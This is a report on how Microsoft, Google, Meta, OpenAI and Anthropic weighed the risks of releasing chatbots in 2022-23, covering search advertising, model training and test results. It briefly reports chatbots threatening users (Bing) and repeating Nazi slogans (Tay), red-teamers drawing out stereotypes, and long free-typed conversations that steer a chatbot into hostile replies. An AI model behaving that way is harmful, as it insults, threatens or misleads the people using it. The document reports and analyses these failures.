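# How Microsoft and Google weighed the risk of launching chatbots in 2023

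## Web search and chatbots before the launches

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing, its web search engine, and let the public talk to it. Within days, some users published conversations in which it had insulted or threatened them. Google, which ran the dominant search engine, had shown off a comparable system in 2021 but kept it largely inside the company. It released a version to the public, called Bard, only in March 2023. Both companies knew that such programs make things up, but they made different decisions about when to release them. A common explanation is that Microsoft had very little of the search market to lose, while Google had nearly all of it. Judging that explanation requires some knowledge of how search earns money and how chatbots generate text.

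### How search advertising earns money

Web search is free to users because advertisers pay for it. An advertiser picks search terms, such as "car insurance", and bids an amount per click. When someone types a matching query, the search engine runs an instant auction, ranks the bidders by price and how likely the user is to click, and places the winning ads among the ordinary results. The advertiser normally pays only if the user clicks. A query about car insurance can therefore earn the search engine several dollars, while one about the height of Everest earns almost nothing.

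Search revenue is roughly the number of paid clicks multiplied by the average price per click. Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2022, the annual filing of Google's parent company, reports that paid clicks rose 10% that year and the price per click fell 1%. Revenue from "Google Search & other" rose 9% to $162.5 billion, 57% of Alphabet's total revenue. The division containing search, YouTube, Android and hardware made an operating profit of $86.6 billion, while Google's cloud business and its experimental ventures lost about $9 billion combined.

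A chatbot disrupts search advertising because it replaces a page of links with a written answer, and a satisfied reader may not click on anything. O'Brien (2023) noted in the Associated Press report *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'* that conversational answers could change the advertising business behind search. They also take more computing power to produce than a list of links. Microsoft, however, stood to gain revenue by taking market share, and estimated that each additional percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in revenue.

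### Who held the market, and what defaults did

Search engines' market shares vary a good deal depending on what is counted. The usual source is StatCounter, a web analytics firm that records which search engines send visitors to sites carrying its code, so its figures measure traffic rather than advertising revenue. Search Engine Land's *These 2 charts show Microsoft Bing’s search market share problem* gives StatCounter's worldwide figures for Bing in October 2022 as 9.92% on desktop computers and 3.59% across all devices. Both were peaks, up from 8.05% and 3.02% in April.

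Google's worldwide share across all devices was almost 93% in February 2023, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft doesn't need to catch up to Google to make billions*. Its desktop share was lower, at 86.71% in April 2023. Statista, also using StatCounter's data, put Google at around 96% on smartphones in 2022. Most of the gap between Bing's desktop and all-device shares arose because Bing had a modest following on desktop computers and almost none on phones. In the United States, where Bing does better than it does worldwide, TechSpot reported a Google share of 86.75% for October 2022. On the measure most favorable to Microsoft, Google led by eight or nine to one.

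Part of that lead came from defaults. The default search engine is the one a browser or phone uses until its owner picks another, and many owners never do. Google pays to be the default. In 2022, Alphabet spent $49 billion on what it calls traffic acquisition costs, which cover payments to browser makers, mobile carriers and phone manufacturers for access to their users, and to outside websites that carry Google's ads. Microsoft did not have to buy its main default, because it makes Windows. Microsoft's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) reports more than 1.4 billion devices running Windows 10 or 11 each month. Both systems come with Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Bing by default. Microsoft's share of search advertising came mostly from Windows PCs.

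The value of being the default search engine is disputed. In August 2024 a US federal court held that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, in large part by paying for default placement. Reason's *Federal Court Rules That Google Illegally Maintained a Monopoly* collects objections to the ruling. In one, the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne argues that people must be going out of their way to use Google, because it has 80% of searches even on Windows devices, where Bing is the default. That is a good argument against the idea that defaults alone explain Google's lead, but it is weaker evidence that defaults are worth little. Google's share on phones, where it usually is the default, was some sixteen points higher than its share on Windows, and a few points of this market are worth billions of dollars a year. (The comparison is loose, since people use phones and PCs for different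 things.) Either way, Microsoft already had a route to an enormous number of searchers, but most of them went past Bing to reach Google, and Microsoft lacked a way to persuade them to stay.

### How a language model produces an answer

The chatbots of 2023 ran on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token, a short word or a fragment of a longer one. During training, the program receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training procedure then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually followed. It does this by minimising the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. This penalty is close to zero when the model is confident in the correct token, and it grows large when the model is confident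 in a wrong one.

A chatbot answers a question by running the same model repeatedly. Its software joins the question to the earlier conversation and to instructions that the company has written and the user does not see. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with a little randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The software adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

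Nothing in the loop checks whether the sentence is true. This hardly matters for the capital of France, because Paris appears as the capital so often in the training text that any other continuation is very improbable. The training text may hold nothing useful about the birthplace of a minor Victorian engineer, but the loop still has to produce a token, and the name of a plausible English town fits the sentence well. The false sentence sounds as assured as the true one because the model learned its tone from reference works and news articles, whether or not they contained the fact. The model then generates text that fits the wrong town, so one error can lead to a paragraph of supporting detail. Engineers call such output a hallucination.

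Google first demonstrated LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), the model that later powered Bard, by having it hold one conversation as the planet Pluto and another as a paper aeroplane, according to Tech Brew's *Google I/O included a conversation with Pluto* (2021). Invented answers were acceptable in this setting because there is no correct account of what Pluto would say. A model that can continue text in the voice of Pluto can also do so in the voice of an encyclopaedia or an angry stranger on a forum, and the earlier conversation strongly influences which voice it uses. Search Engine Land's coverage of the same event reported Google's concern that models trained on internet data could reproduce hate speech or misleading information.

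Microsoft's new Bing also ran web searches, added the results to the text the model was continuing, and cited its sources, as Bass (2023) reported for Bloomberg in *Microsoft just unveiled its big play for A.I*. Searching helps with recent events and obscure facts, and the citations let readers check the answers. However, a model can still merge two pages into one false claim or cite a real page that does not support its sentence.

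### What training on human ratings changes

A model fresh from predicting internet text makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well continue with three more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers therefore train it further on human judgements, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used a version of it in three stages. People first wrote examples of good answers, and the model trained on those. Other people then compared several of the model's answers to the same question and ranked them. From these rankings OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to give any answer *x* a score *r(x)* such that

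P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Raters should prefer each of two answers with equal scores half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. In the last stage, the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. A penalty for differing too much from the earlier model keeps the text from degenerating into odd phrasing that scores well.

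After this training, the model noticeably does better at answering the question, keeping a polite tone and declining some requests. Accuracy improves less reliably, because the method rewards what raters liked, and a rater who does not know where the Victorian engineer was born may well prefer a fluent answer to a hesitant one. Raters also see only a sample of conversations, mostly short and ordinary, so a user who argues with a chatbot for two hours may draw out behavior that no rater has seen. The training makes hostile text less likely, but with millions of conversations a day, even rare failures happen often.

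A company can respond to that gap by testing for longer before release, or by releasing the product and learning from what users find. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, favored the second approach at the Bing launch. O'Brien quotes him as saying that building AI around human preferences and social norms was not something "you're going to do" in a laboratory, and that it had to happen out in the world.

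### Position and risk

An incumbent is the company that leads a product market at the time of a launch decision. A challenger has a small share of that market and is trying to take more from the incumbent. At the end of 2022, Google was the incumbent in web search and Microsoft was a challenger.

These labels apply to a market, not to a whole company. Microsoft had revenue of $198 billion and operating income of $83 billion in the year to June 2022, more operating income than Alphabet earned in calendar 2022. Its search business was small by comparison. Search Engine Land reported in spring 2023 that Microsoft's search and advertising revenue was just over $3 billion in a quarter. Google's search revenue had averaged about $41 billion a quarter in 2022. Microsoft could therefore pay for an expensive launch with profits from its other businesses, but a bad chatbot might damage its reputation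 with business customers. Google was itself a challenger in cloud computing. In the market for chatbots, the leader in early 2023 was OpenAI, and both larger companies were trying to catch up or, in Microsoft's case, to share in the lead through its investment in OpenAI.

Launch risk is the harm that releasing a product may do to users or to the company's reputation, revenue or legal standing. It includes slow and hidden harms, such as a leak of private data or a gradual loss of advertising income. Visible behavioural risk is the narrower chance that a chatbot will say false, hostile or dangerous things where users can see and publish them, since a screenshot is enough for a news story. Jason Wong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, was referring to this risk when he told O'Brien that reputational risk would be "at the forefront" for Microsoft if Bing gave inaccurate answers.

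The same chatbot behaviour can harm one company more than another. In December 2022, Google's executives told staff that errors posed a far greater reputational risk to Google than to a start-up because Google already had billions of users, according to a CNBC account that Bass cites. A company's safety tolerance is how much known or suspected misbehaviour it accepts when it decides to release a product. This is harder to observe than a launch date, since a company may release early because it tolerates more misbehaviour, expects less of it, or has more to gain.

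Google announced LaMDA eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and announced Bard less than ten weeks after that release. Several of the releases below were limited previews, open at first to people on a waiting list or in a restricted group, and later to more users.

| Date | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2021 | Google | Announces LaMDA at its I/O developer conference |
| 5 August 2022 | Meta | Releases the chatbot BlenderBot 3 in the United States |
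| 25 August 2022 | Google | Opens sign-ups for AI Test Kitchen, an app with restricted LaMDA demonstrations |
| 15 November 2022 | Meta | Releases Galactica, a model for scientific text, and withdraws the demo two days later |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI | Releases ChatGPT to the public |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft | Announces a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI |
| 6 February 2023 | Google | Announces Bard and opens it to "trusted testers" |
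| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft | Starts a limited preview of the new Bing on desktop |
| 16 February 2023 | Microsoft | *The New York Times* publishes a long conversation with the Bing chatbot, which calls itself Sydney |
| 17 February 2023 | Microsoft | Limits the length of Bing conversations |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-4, which Microsoft confirms is the model behind the new Bing |
| 21 March 2023 | Google | Opens a waiting list for Bard in the United States and the United Kingdom |
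| 4 May 2023 | Microsoft | Drops the waiting list for the Bing chatbot |
| 10 May 2023 | Google | Drops the waiting list for Bard and extends it to more than 180 countries and territories |

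## Google keeps LaMDA from the public, 2020 to 2022

Google had a chatbot that could hold an open-ended conversation almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer, started it as a side project around the time Google published its AI principles in 2018, and called it Meena. Google kept it private for years while De Freitas and other researchers refined its replies, and some employees worried about the risks of such programs, according to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article.

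### Meena

Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, described Meena publicly in January 2020. (Adiwardana is De Freitas, who uses both surnames.) They trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversation, where each example was one message together with up to seven that came before it. They measured how well it predicted the next token by its perplexity, which is e raised to the average training penalty:

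perplexity = e^(average of −log *p*).

Meena's best perplexity was 10.2, so it was about as uncertain of each next token as if it were choosing evenly among ten.

The researchers had people chat with Meena and had raters judge whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The score was the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. The second question penalized evasive replies. A program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific, so it scored 35%. People scored 86%, Meena 79%, and the best of the other chatbots 56%. Versions of Meena with lower perplexity scored higher, and the link was so close (R² = 0.93) that the researchers thought better prediction alone might produce near-human conversation.

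The score was little help in judging whether Meena was fit for the public. Raters were supposed to mark false replies as not making sense, but the fixed set of test conversations was mostly small talk, with no requests for facts such as the speed of a cheetah. A separate program filtered out replies that might be toxic, and the researchers did not report how often it failed. In about a third of chats with the basic version, Meena began to repeat itself towards the end. In one, it kept answering that it would love to go to Japan while the user accused it of lying. The researchers fixed most of this with a rule that deleted repetitive replies.

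In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, the post announcing Meena on Google's research blog, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) gave safety and bias as the reason for "not currently releasing an external research demo". They wrote that Google might share the trained model within months, but it did not. Citing the Journal's article, 9to5Google (2023) reported that the team had wanted a limited release, like the one OpenAI gave its language model GPT-2, and that Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. If so, De Freitas had put his name to a public explanation for a decision he opposed.

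Such caution was common at the time. Clark (2020) noted in an AI research newsletter that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages over several months and that Microsoft had announced its own conversational model, DialoGPT, without letting people try it. Microsoft did publish the model, and Adiwardana and colleagues tested it against Meena. Microsoft was a challenger in search in 2020, as in 2023, so even a company without a dominant search engine could be wary of a chatbot.

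### What LaMDA's tests measured

The project continued under the name LaMDA, with a model about fifty times the size of Meena. Google demonstrated it in May 2021 and published the test results in January 2022. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) kept the two questions about conversation, added a third about whether a reply was interesting, and introduced measures of safety and groundedness.

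Google's researchers wrote safety rules for LaMDA based on the company's AI principles. The rules covered violence, slurs and conspiracy theories, but they also forbade medical and financial advice, including advice on loans and insurance. People often use search engines to ask about these subjects, and advertisers pay a lot to reach them. A chatbot that followed the rules would have had to limit its answers to some of the most valuable queries.

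Volunteers and paid workers then held about 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, some natural, some on sensitive topics and some intended to provoke unsafe replies. A reply counted as safe if, for each rule, at least two of three raters found no violation. Groundedness was the share of replies making claims about the outside world that an authoritative source could support.

The ratings served mainly to filter replies. LaMDA wrote several candidate replies, predicted how raters would judge each one, and discarded any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold. It ranked the rest by

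3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and sent the winner. Google also trained the model to check its drafts with a search tool. In one example a user asked about the Australian sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the first draft stated that she had inspired Miró. Searches turned up nothing to support this, so the final reply mentioned her background in Japanese flower arranging and gave a link.

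These are the scores for the largest model, with 137 billion parameters, before and after the additional training:

| Share of replies that were | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 95.2% |
| Grounded, among those making factual claims | 57.9% | 73.2% |

Even with a search tool, more than a quarter of LaMDA's factual replies had no support in a known source, and it still made simple mistakes. In one conversation, LaMDA correctly said that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, but when the user asked what he had collected in space, it replied that he had brought back moon rocks.

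The safety score implies that about 70 of the 1,458 provocations in the test drew a reply that broke a rule. In *LaMDA*, Google's blog post on the results, Cheng and Thoppilan (2022) noted that the safety and groundedness tests were especially difficult, so ordinary users would have met fewer failures. But the safety conversations lasted only five to ten exchanges, and Thoppilan and colleagues admitted that most of their testers found common problems rather than the rare ones that millions of users would run into.

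Making the model bigger did not solve the safety problem. Without the additional training, a model of 2 billion parameters scored 84.8% for safety, and one nearly seventy times larger scored 88.0%. The additional training raised the smaller model's score to 93.8%. Google could expect larger models to converse better, but it had little reason to think that size alone would make them safe enough for the public. Thoppilan and colleagues called their work a recipe for eventually producing "production-ready versions" of LaMDA, and Cheng and Thoppilan called it "very early work".

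### Google's internal review

Most public knowledge of how Google decided against releasing LaMDA comes from the Journal's article. Several other outlets summarized that article, so their agreement adds little evidence. De Freitas and a colleague, Noam Shazeer, tried several times to make the chatbot available outside Google. Business Insider lists attempts to give it to outside researchers, add it to Google Assistant (the company's voice assistant) and offer a public demo. Executives blocked them all on grounds of safety and fairness. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, personally asked both men to stay, but they left near the end of 2021 to start their own company. They had already left when Google published the LaMDA test results they had helped produce.

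Executives cited Google's AI principles as the standard. The first, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020), is to be socially beneficial, with likely benefits "substantially exceeding the foreseeable risks and downsides". Others require the company to avoid unfair bias and to test for safety, but none includes a number. A Google spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years. Google has not published a score that LaMDA would have had to reach, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it failed a fixed test or whether the test became harder as Google had more to lose. Thoppilan and colleagues suggested that different uses might call for different levels of safety, depending on their risks and benefits.

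### AI Test Kitchen

Google's first public trial of LaMDA tightly limited users' conversations with it. Pichai presented the app, AI Test Kitchen, in May 2022 and warned that its demonstrations might produce offensive text, 9to5Google reported. Thousands of employees had already used LaMDA by then, and Pichai credited them with reducing inaccurate and offensive replies, according to *Google Demos New Conversational AI Model and Opens AI Test Kitchen*. From 25 August, people in the United States could request access, and Google admitted them in small groups (SiliconANGLE, *Google begins rolling out its AI Test Kitchen machine learning app*, 2022). Australia followed in October.

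The app had three demonstrations. In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA described a scene there, but the user could then only choose among questions the software suggested. "List It" divided a goal, such as making a pizza, into steps, which the user could divide further. Only "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)" was an open conversation. Gizmodo Australia found that LaMDA played the part of a tennis ball in this demonstration. LaMDA's designers had trained it to keep talking about dogs if the user tried to change the subject.

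Having users choose from a short menu of questions limited the main way they can lead a chatbot astray, which is to type freely for long enough to gradually build up a setting where hostile or bizarre replies fit. Specialists whom Google had asked to attack the model had also got it to produce stereotypes about gender and culture, and Google responded with further safeguards, including a filter for text that broke its policies. Chung (2022), in *Aussies, join us in the AI Test Kitchen*, wrote that these protections had "minimised the risk, but not eliminated it".

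Engadget's *Google is taking reservations to talk to its supposedly-sentient chatbot* traced such restrictions to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to repeat Nazi slogans in 2016. In the article's view, Microsoft and most of the field had taken the lesson seriously.

Chung, who headed Google's research in Australia, also wrote that outside feedback was now the most helpful step for improving LaMDA. The app asked users to mark replies as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. Nadella would make a similar argument for learning from the public at the Bing launch. In 2022, though, Google sought feedback only from small groups using three narrow demonstrations. None was designed for looking up facts, so Google could learn little from the app about how LaMDA would perform in search.

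### The December 2022 staff meeting

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within days. At a Google staff meeting the following week, one of the most popular questions was whether the company had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA "for a while". According to CNBC's report, reprinted by Newsio (2022), Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but that mistakes would hurt Google more, because people have to be able to trust its answers. Dean spoke of "reputational risk" and said that Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup".

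He also said that language models "can make stuff up" and might tell you that elephants lay the largest eggs. He said factual errors mattered most for search, while bias and toxicity were the chief worries for other products. The following weekend, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a similar warning about ChatGPT, tweeting that it was "a mistake to be relying on it for anything important right now". OpenAI could release a product with that warning, but CNBC observed that Google could not.

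Gizmodo took the meeting to mean that Google would not rush its models out, but Dean also told staff that Google was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", and Pichai promised "a lot" for 2023. On 1 February a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the company was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe. Five days later Google announced Bard. Google had had only two months since the meeting to stop its model from inventing facts, so ChatGPT probably had more to do with the change than better test results did.

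The remarks also need some discounting because Pichai and Dean were answering employees who feared that Google had fallen behind, and it is more comfortable to call a delay prudent than to call it a mistake. Still, Google had already given safety as its reason in January 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

### Why Google waited

Concern for trust in search fits LaMDA's results well, because an error rate that is tolerable in a toy is a serious problem in a service that billions of people use to check facts. Wrong answers there would harm users as well as Google's reputation. But this concern explains some of the refusals less well. Executives reportedly also blocked sending LaMDA to a few outside researchers, which would have put no false answers into search results. In that case, they were more likely worried that offensive output would become public under Google's name.

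The evidence that Google feared for its advertising revenue is second-hand. Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened* relays the Journal's finding that executives worried about harm to a search advertising business worth more than $200 billion, though that figure is too high for search alone. The fear would have been reasonable. Former colleagues told the Journal that De Freitas and Shazeer expected their chatbot to transform the way people search, which could reduce Google's income from ordinary results pages. But this was a reason to wait only while competitors also waited. After ChatGPT came out, Morgan Stanley analysts described how language models might take market share from Google, and keeping LaMDA private could no longer prevent that.

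Some accounts link the delay to Google's public disputes over AI, and Android Police names two. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics research, left in December 2020 in a conflict over a paper about the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. In June 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that LaMDA was sentient, and Google later dismissed him. Both episodes embarrassed the company and may have made executives more nervous. Neither can have started the delay, because Google had refused to release Meena before Gebru left, and De Freitas and Shazeer had given up and left before Lemoine spoke out. Google opened sign-ups for AI Test Kitchen about two months after Lemoine's claim, so that dispute did not stop it from taking a small step towards release.

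Concern about regulators is the least well-supported explanation for Google's decision to keep LaMDA from the public. Google was under antitrust scrutiny throughout the period, which gave it a reason to avoid scandal. In December 2022 James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, told a conference that AI came with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges". Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, added that regulators might step in if companies were careless. But Manyika's remark was about the technology and did not connect the decision on LaMDA to any regulator.

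Praveen Seshadri blamed the way Google worked. Google had bought his software company, AppSheet, shortly before the pandemic, and he left when his three-year retention period ended. In *The maze is in the mouse* (February 2023), he described more than 175,000 capable employees who got very little done while "trapped in a maze of approvals, launch processes, legal reviews" and meetings. He wrote, as quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2023), that Google lacked mission and urgency, had delusions of exceptionalism and was mismanaged, and that its advertising business made so much money that it hid "all other sins".

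Seshadri worked in Google's cloud division rather than on chatbots, and he wrote when Google seemed to have been overtaken. A slow bureaucracy might explain a launch delayed by months, but according to the Journal, executives considered specific proposals and rejected them. His point about advertising is more useful, because if steady profits from search had removed the urgency from the rest of the company, Google's slowness was partly a result of its market position.

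De Freitas and Shazeer declined to comment for the Journal's article. Elsewhere in 2023, Shazeer said that large companies were nervous of launching something that could say anything, and that they weighed what they were risking against what they had to gain. He was running a rival chatbot company by then, so he was not a neutral source, but his account does explain the timing. Before ChatGPT, Google could see how a public chatbot might harm it, and no competitor had yet shown how many people would want one.

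## Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic make different choices in 2022

While Google was admitting people to AI Test Kitchen in small groups, three other companies made different choices about releasing their own language models. Meta, which owns Facebook, put its Galactica model online on 15 November 2022 and took the public demo down two days later. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November and kept it up. Anthropic, a startup that former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021, had a working version of its chatbot Claude by the summer of 2022 but did not launch it until March 2023. Meta and Anthropic both did the opposite of what one would expect if companies with more to lose were more likely to wait.

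### Galactica

Meta's researchers hoped Galactica would help scientists in ways that search engines could not. They trained it on 106 billion tokens, mostly from 48 million scientific papers and similar documents (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022, *Galactica*). They expected such models to write literature reviews, encyclopedia articles and lecture notes on request, and to become the usual way to look up scientific knowledge.

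Taylor and colleagues knew that Galactica made things up. On TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects, its largest version chose the true answer 26% of the time. Two other large models scored 21% and 19%, but Taylor and colleagues still called the result low. They wrote that some way of assuring correct output would be "critical for production applications". They were more confident about offensive text. In a test that pairs a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, Galactica favored the former in 60.5% of pairs, against 67.2% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. An unbiased model would score 50%.

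Every output in the demo carried a warning that the text might be unreliable and that language models were prone to hallucinate, according to AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*. Meta's publicity was bolder. On the day of the release, Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, tweeted that users could type in some text and get a paper with "relevant references, formulas, and everything", MIT Technology Review reported (quoted in Hasnain, 2022).

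False references were among the first problems with Galactica. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, asked it about facts he knew personally and found that every answer was wrong or biased but sounded authoritative. It attributed invented papers to real researchers at Meta and Google, and he feared that other scientists would cite them. The blog AI Weirdness asked for a citation for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion, which has never happened. Galactica cited a history of the laser dated 1939, before the laser was invented. The demo also produced antisemitic text, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*.

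Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told AI Business that such fluent, wrong text was "entirely predictable". Ross Taylor, who led the project, more or less agreed a year later. In a statement that Willison (2023) reposted, he wrote that his eight-person team had been overstretched and released "a base model without checks", meaning one not trained on human ratings. He added that the team had foreseen the criticisms but hoped that four disclaimers about hallucinations would let people try the model "warts and all".

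Taylor gave a fuller account to Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*. His team wanted to be first. They thought a demo might be premature but would quickly show them what people asked for and help them catch up with OpenAI, which had far more staff. They also knew that people might not be ready for it, "especially with the Meta branding". To get better prose, they had raised the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token, which made the citations less accurate. The demo blocked certain words, but this also stopped harmless requests and drew complaints.

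Meta paused the demo on 17 November but kept the models available to researchers, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). LeCun complained that it was no longer possible to "have some fun by casually misusing it". Joelle Pineau, who ran AI research at Meta, later said that the company withdrew the demo so that people would not be misled into using it, and that Meta had probably misjudged expectations (VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023)). Taylor told Lambert that the true reasons would astonish people, but that he was not sure he could discuss them. It is therefore unclear how far Meta was protecting its reputation and how far it was protecting users.

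### ChatGPT

OpenAI's model had plenty of known faults too. "It couldn't even do arithmetic," Liam Fedus, who worked on it, recalled in The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) listed the model's tendency to write "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" first among its limitations and gave three reasons it was hard to fix. During reinforcement learning, there was no source of truth to check answers against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Training it to copy answers written by people did not solve the problem either, because the right answer depends on what the model has learned, and the person writing the example may know more or less.

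OpenAI also warned in the announcement that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, and that the filter it had added would miss some unsafe text. The company called ChatGPT a research preview, made it free, and asked users to report bad answers. It also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in credits for its paid services.

ChatGPT corrected a false premise that InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained by much the same method, had accepted. In OpenAI's example, a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506 before imagining what he might have made of the visit. Galactica's invented fusion reference was the same kind of failure as InstructGPT's reply, since both models continued from a false premise.

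ChatGPT still invented facts, and people noticed at once. The newsletter article *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* described many tweets from people testing ChatGPT's limits and concluded that it had not overcome the weaknesses of earlier models. But the VentureBeat reporter whom Galactica had disappointed asked ChatGPT for antisemitic jokes and was pleased to find some safeguards. OpenAI left the service running and promised regular updates.

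OpenAI did not expect an enormous audience when it launched ChatGPT in November. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realize the launch had happened, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2023) excerpted. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It passed a million in five days. OpenAI clearly tolerated known errors in what it expected to be a small experiment, but the launch is weaker evidence of how much risk it would have accepted for a product with a million users.

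### Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo reported in the TIME article *Inside Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, made the decision that summer, when the company had about 50 employees. Anthropic therefore had no public product that needed a warning label or that outsiders could criticize.

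Amodei told TIME that he had held Claude back to avoid setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Anthropic knew that language models could be toxic, unreliable and dishonest, but his stated reason had little to do with those flaws. The harm he feared would have come mainly from how competitors reacted to Claude, so making it better behaved would not have removed the risk, and might have increased it by impressing them more.

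Almost all the evidence for this account comes from Anthropic, which published it only after ChatGPT had shown how valuable an early chatbot could be. By then, saying that it had held one back made the company look good. Anthropic may also have doubted that 50 people could run a service for the general public, though Amodei has not given that as a reason. His account is supported by the fact that the explanation has stayed much the same. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technologies. In February 2026 Amodei again spoke of an arms race, and called the delay "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026)). Perrigo estimated that the delay probably cost billions of dollars.

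What a company is willing to give up can be good evidence of what it cares about. In a 2023 report, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, applied the idea of "costly signals" to the release of language models. Costly signals are statements or actions that the sender can't go back on without harm to itself. But a signal works only if others see it, and Anthropic publicly explained its decision to delay Claude only in March 2023. In 2022 the delay could slow a race only by keeping Claude's abilities out of view, and ChatGPT started one about three months later anyway. Amodei told TIME he suspected he had been right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Some critics object that Anthropic adds to the competitive pressure simply by building such advanced models, whenever it releases them.

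### LeCun's argument

In January 2023, reporters asked why the large companies had nothing like ChatGPT. LeCun raised the question himself on a video call and answered that Google and Meta both had "a lot to lose" from systems that make things up, according to ZDNet's *ChatGPT is 'not particularly innovative,' and 'nothing revolutionary'*. In a tweet that month, he argued that an established company has less to gain and more to lose from a seriously flawed public demo than "cash-hungry startups" do. He added that Google and Meta could have released such demos but would not (Fast Company's *Why Meta's Yann LeCun isn't buying the AI doomer narrative*).

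This fits Google's restraint with LaMDA, but it is an odd description of Meta. Carpenter (2023) pointed out in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative.'* that Meta had released two comparable systems in the previous six months. The first, the chatbot BlenderBot 3, sometimes gave incoherent, offensive or conspiratorial replies, and it brought Meta a good deal of bad press in August. Meta still released Galactica three months later. LeCun had promoted Galactica himself, so his claim that Meta would not release such systems describes the company's attitude after the demo failed much better than its attitude before.

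Meta did become more careful. When it released its next model, LLaMA, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get access. LeCun said this was because people "threw vitriol at our face" over Galactica. (Someone leaked the model a week later.)

LeCun was also talking about company size, which is different from leading a market. Meta was the incumbent in social networking but had no scientific search business, so Galactica put none of its revenue at risk, whereas a good chatbot threatened Google's search advertising. Meta's launch is therefore evidence against the idea that large companies wait, but not against the narrower idea that incumbents avoid endangering the market they lead.

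Galactica's withdrawal supports LeCun's argument better than its launch does. Both Galactica and ChatGPT invented facts and drew criticism within days, but only Meta took its product down. Taylor told Lambert that people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election, and that the language model revolution was always going to start at a company with "less reputational baggage". Taylor and LeCun both had reason to blame Meta's reputation rather than Galactica. Still, a company with a poor reputation could expect less patience from the public than one that few people had heard of.

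Size can also push a company towards launching. Chirag Shah, who studies information access, told MIT Technology Review that big technology companies feel they must release these systems because "otherwise someone else might". Taylor's hurry to be first fits this account. A large company has to weigh the risk of losing out to competitors against the damage a flawed product could do to it, which was LeCun's concern. Which risk matters more depends on how close the competition seems, so size alone does not predict whether a company will launch.

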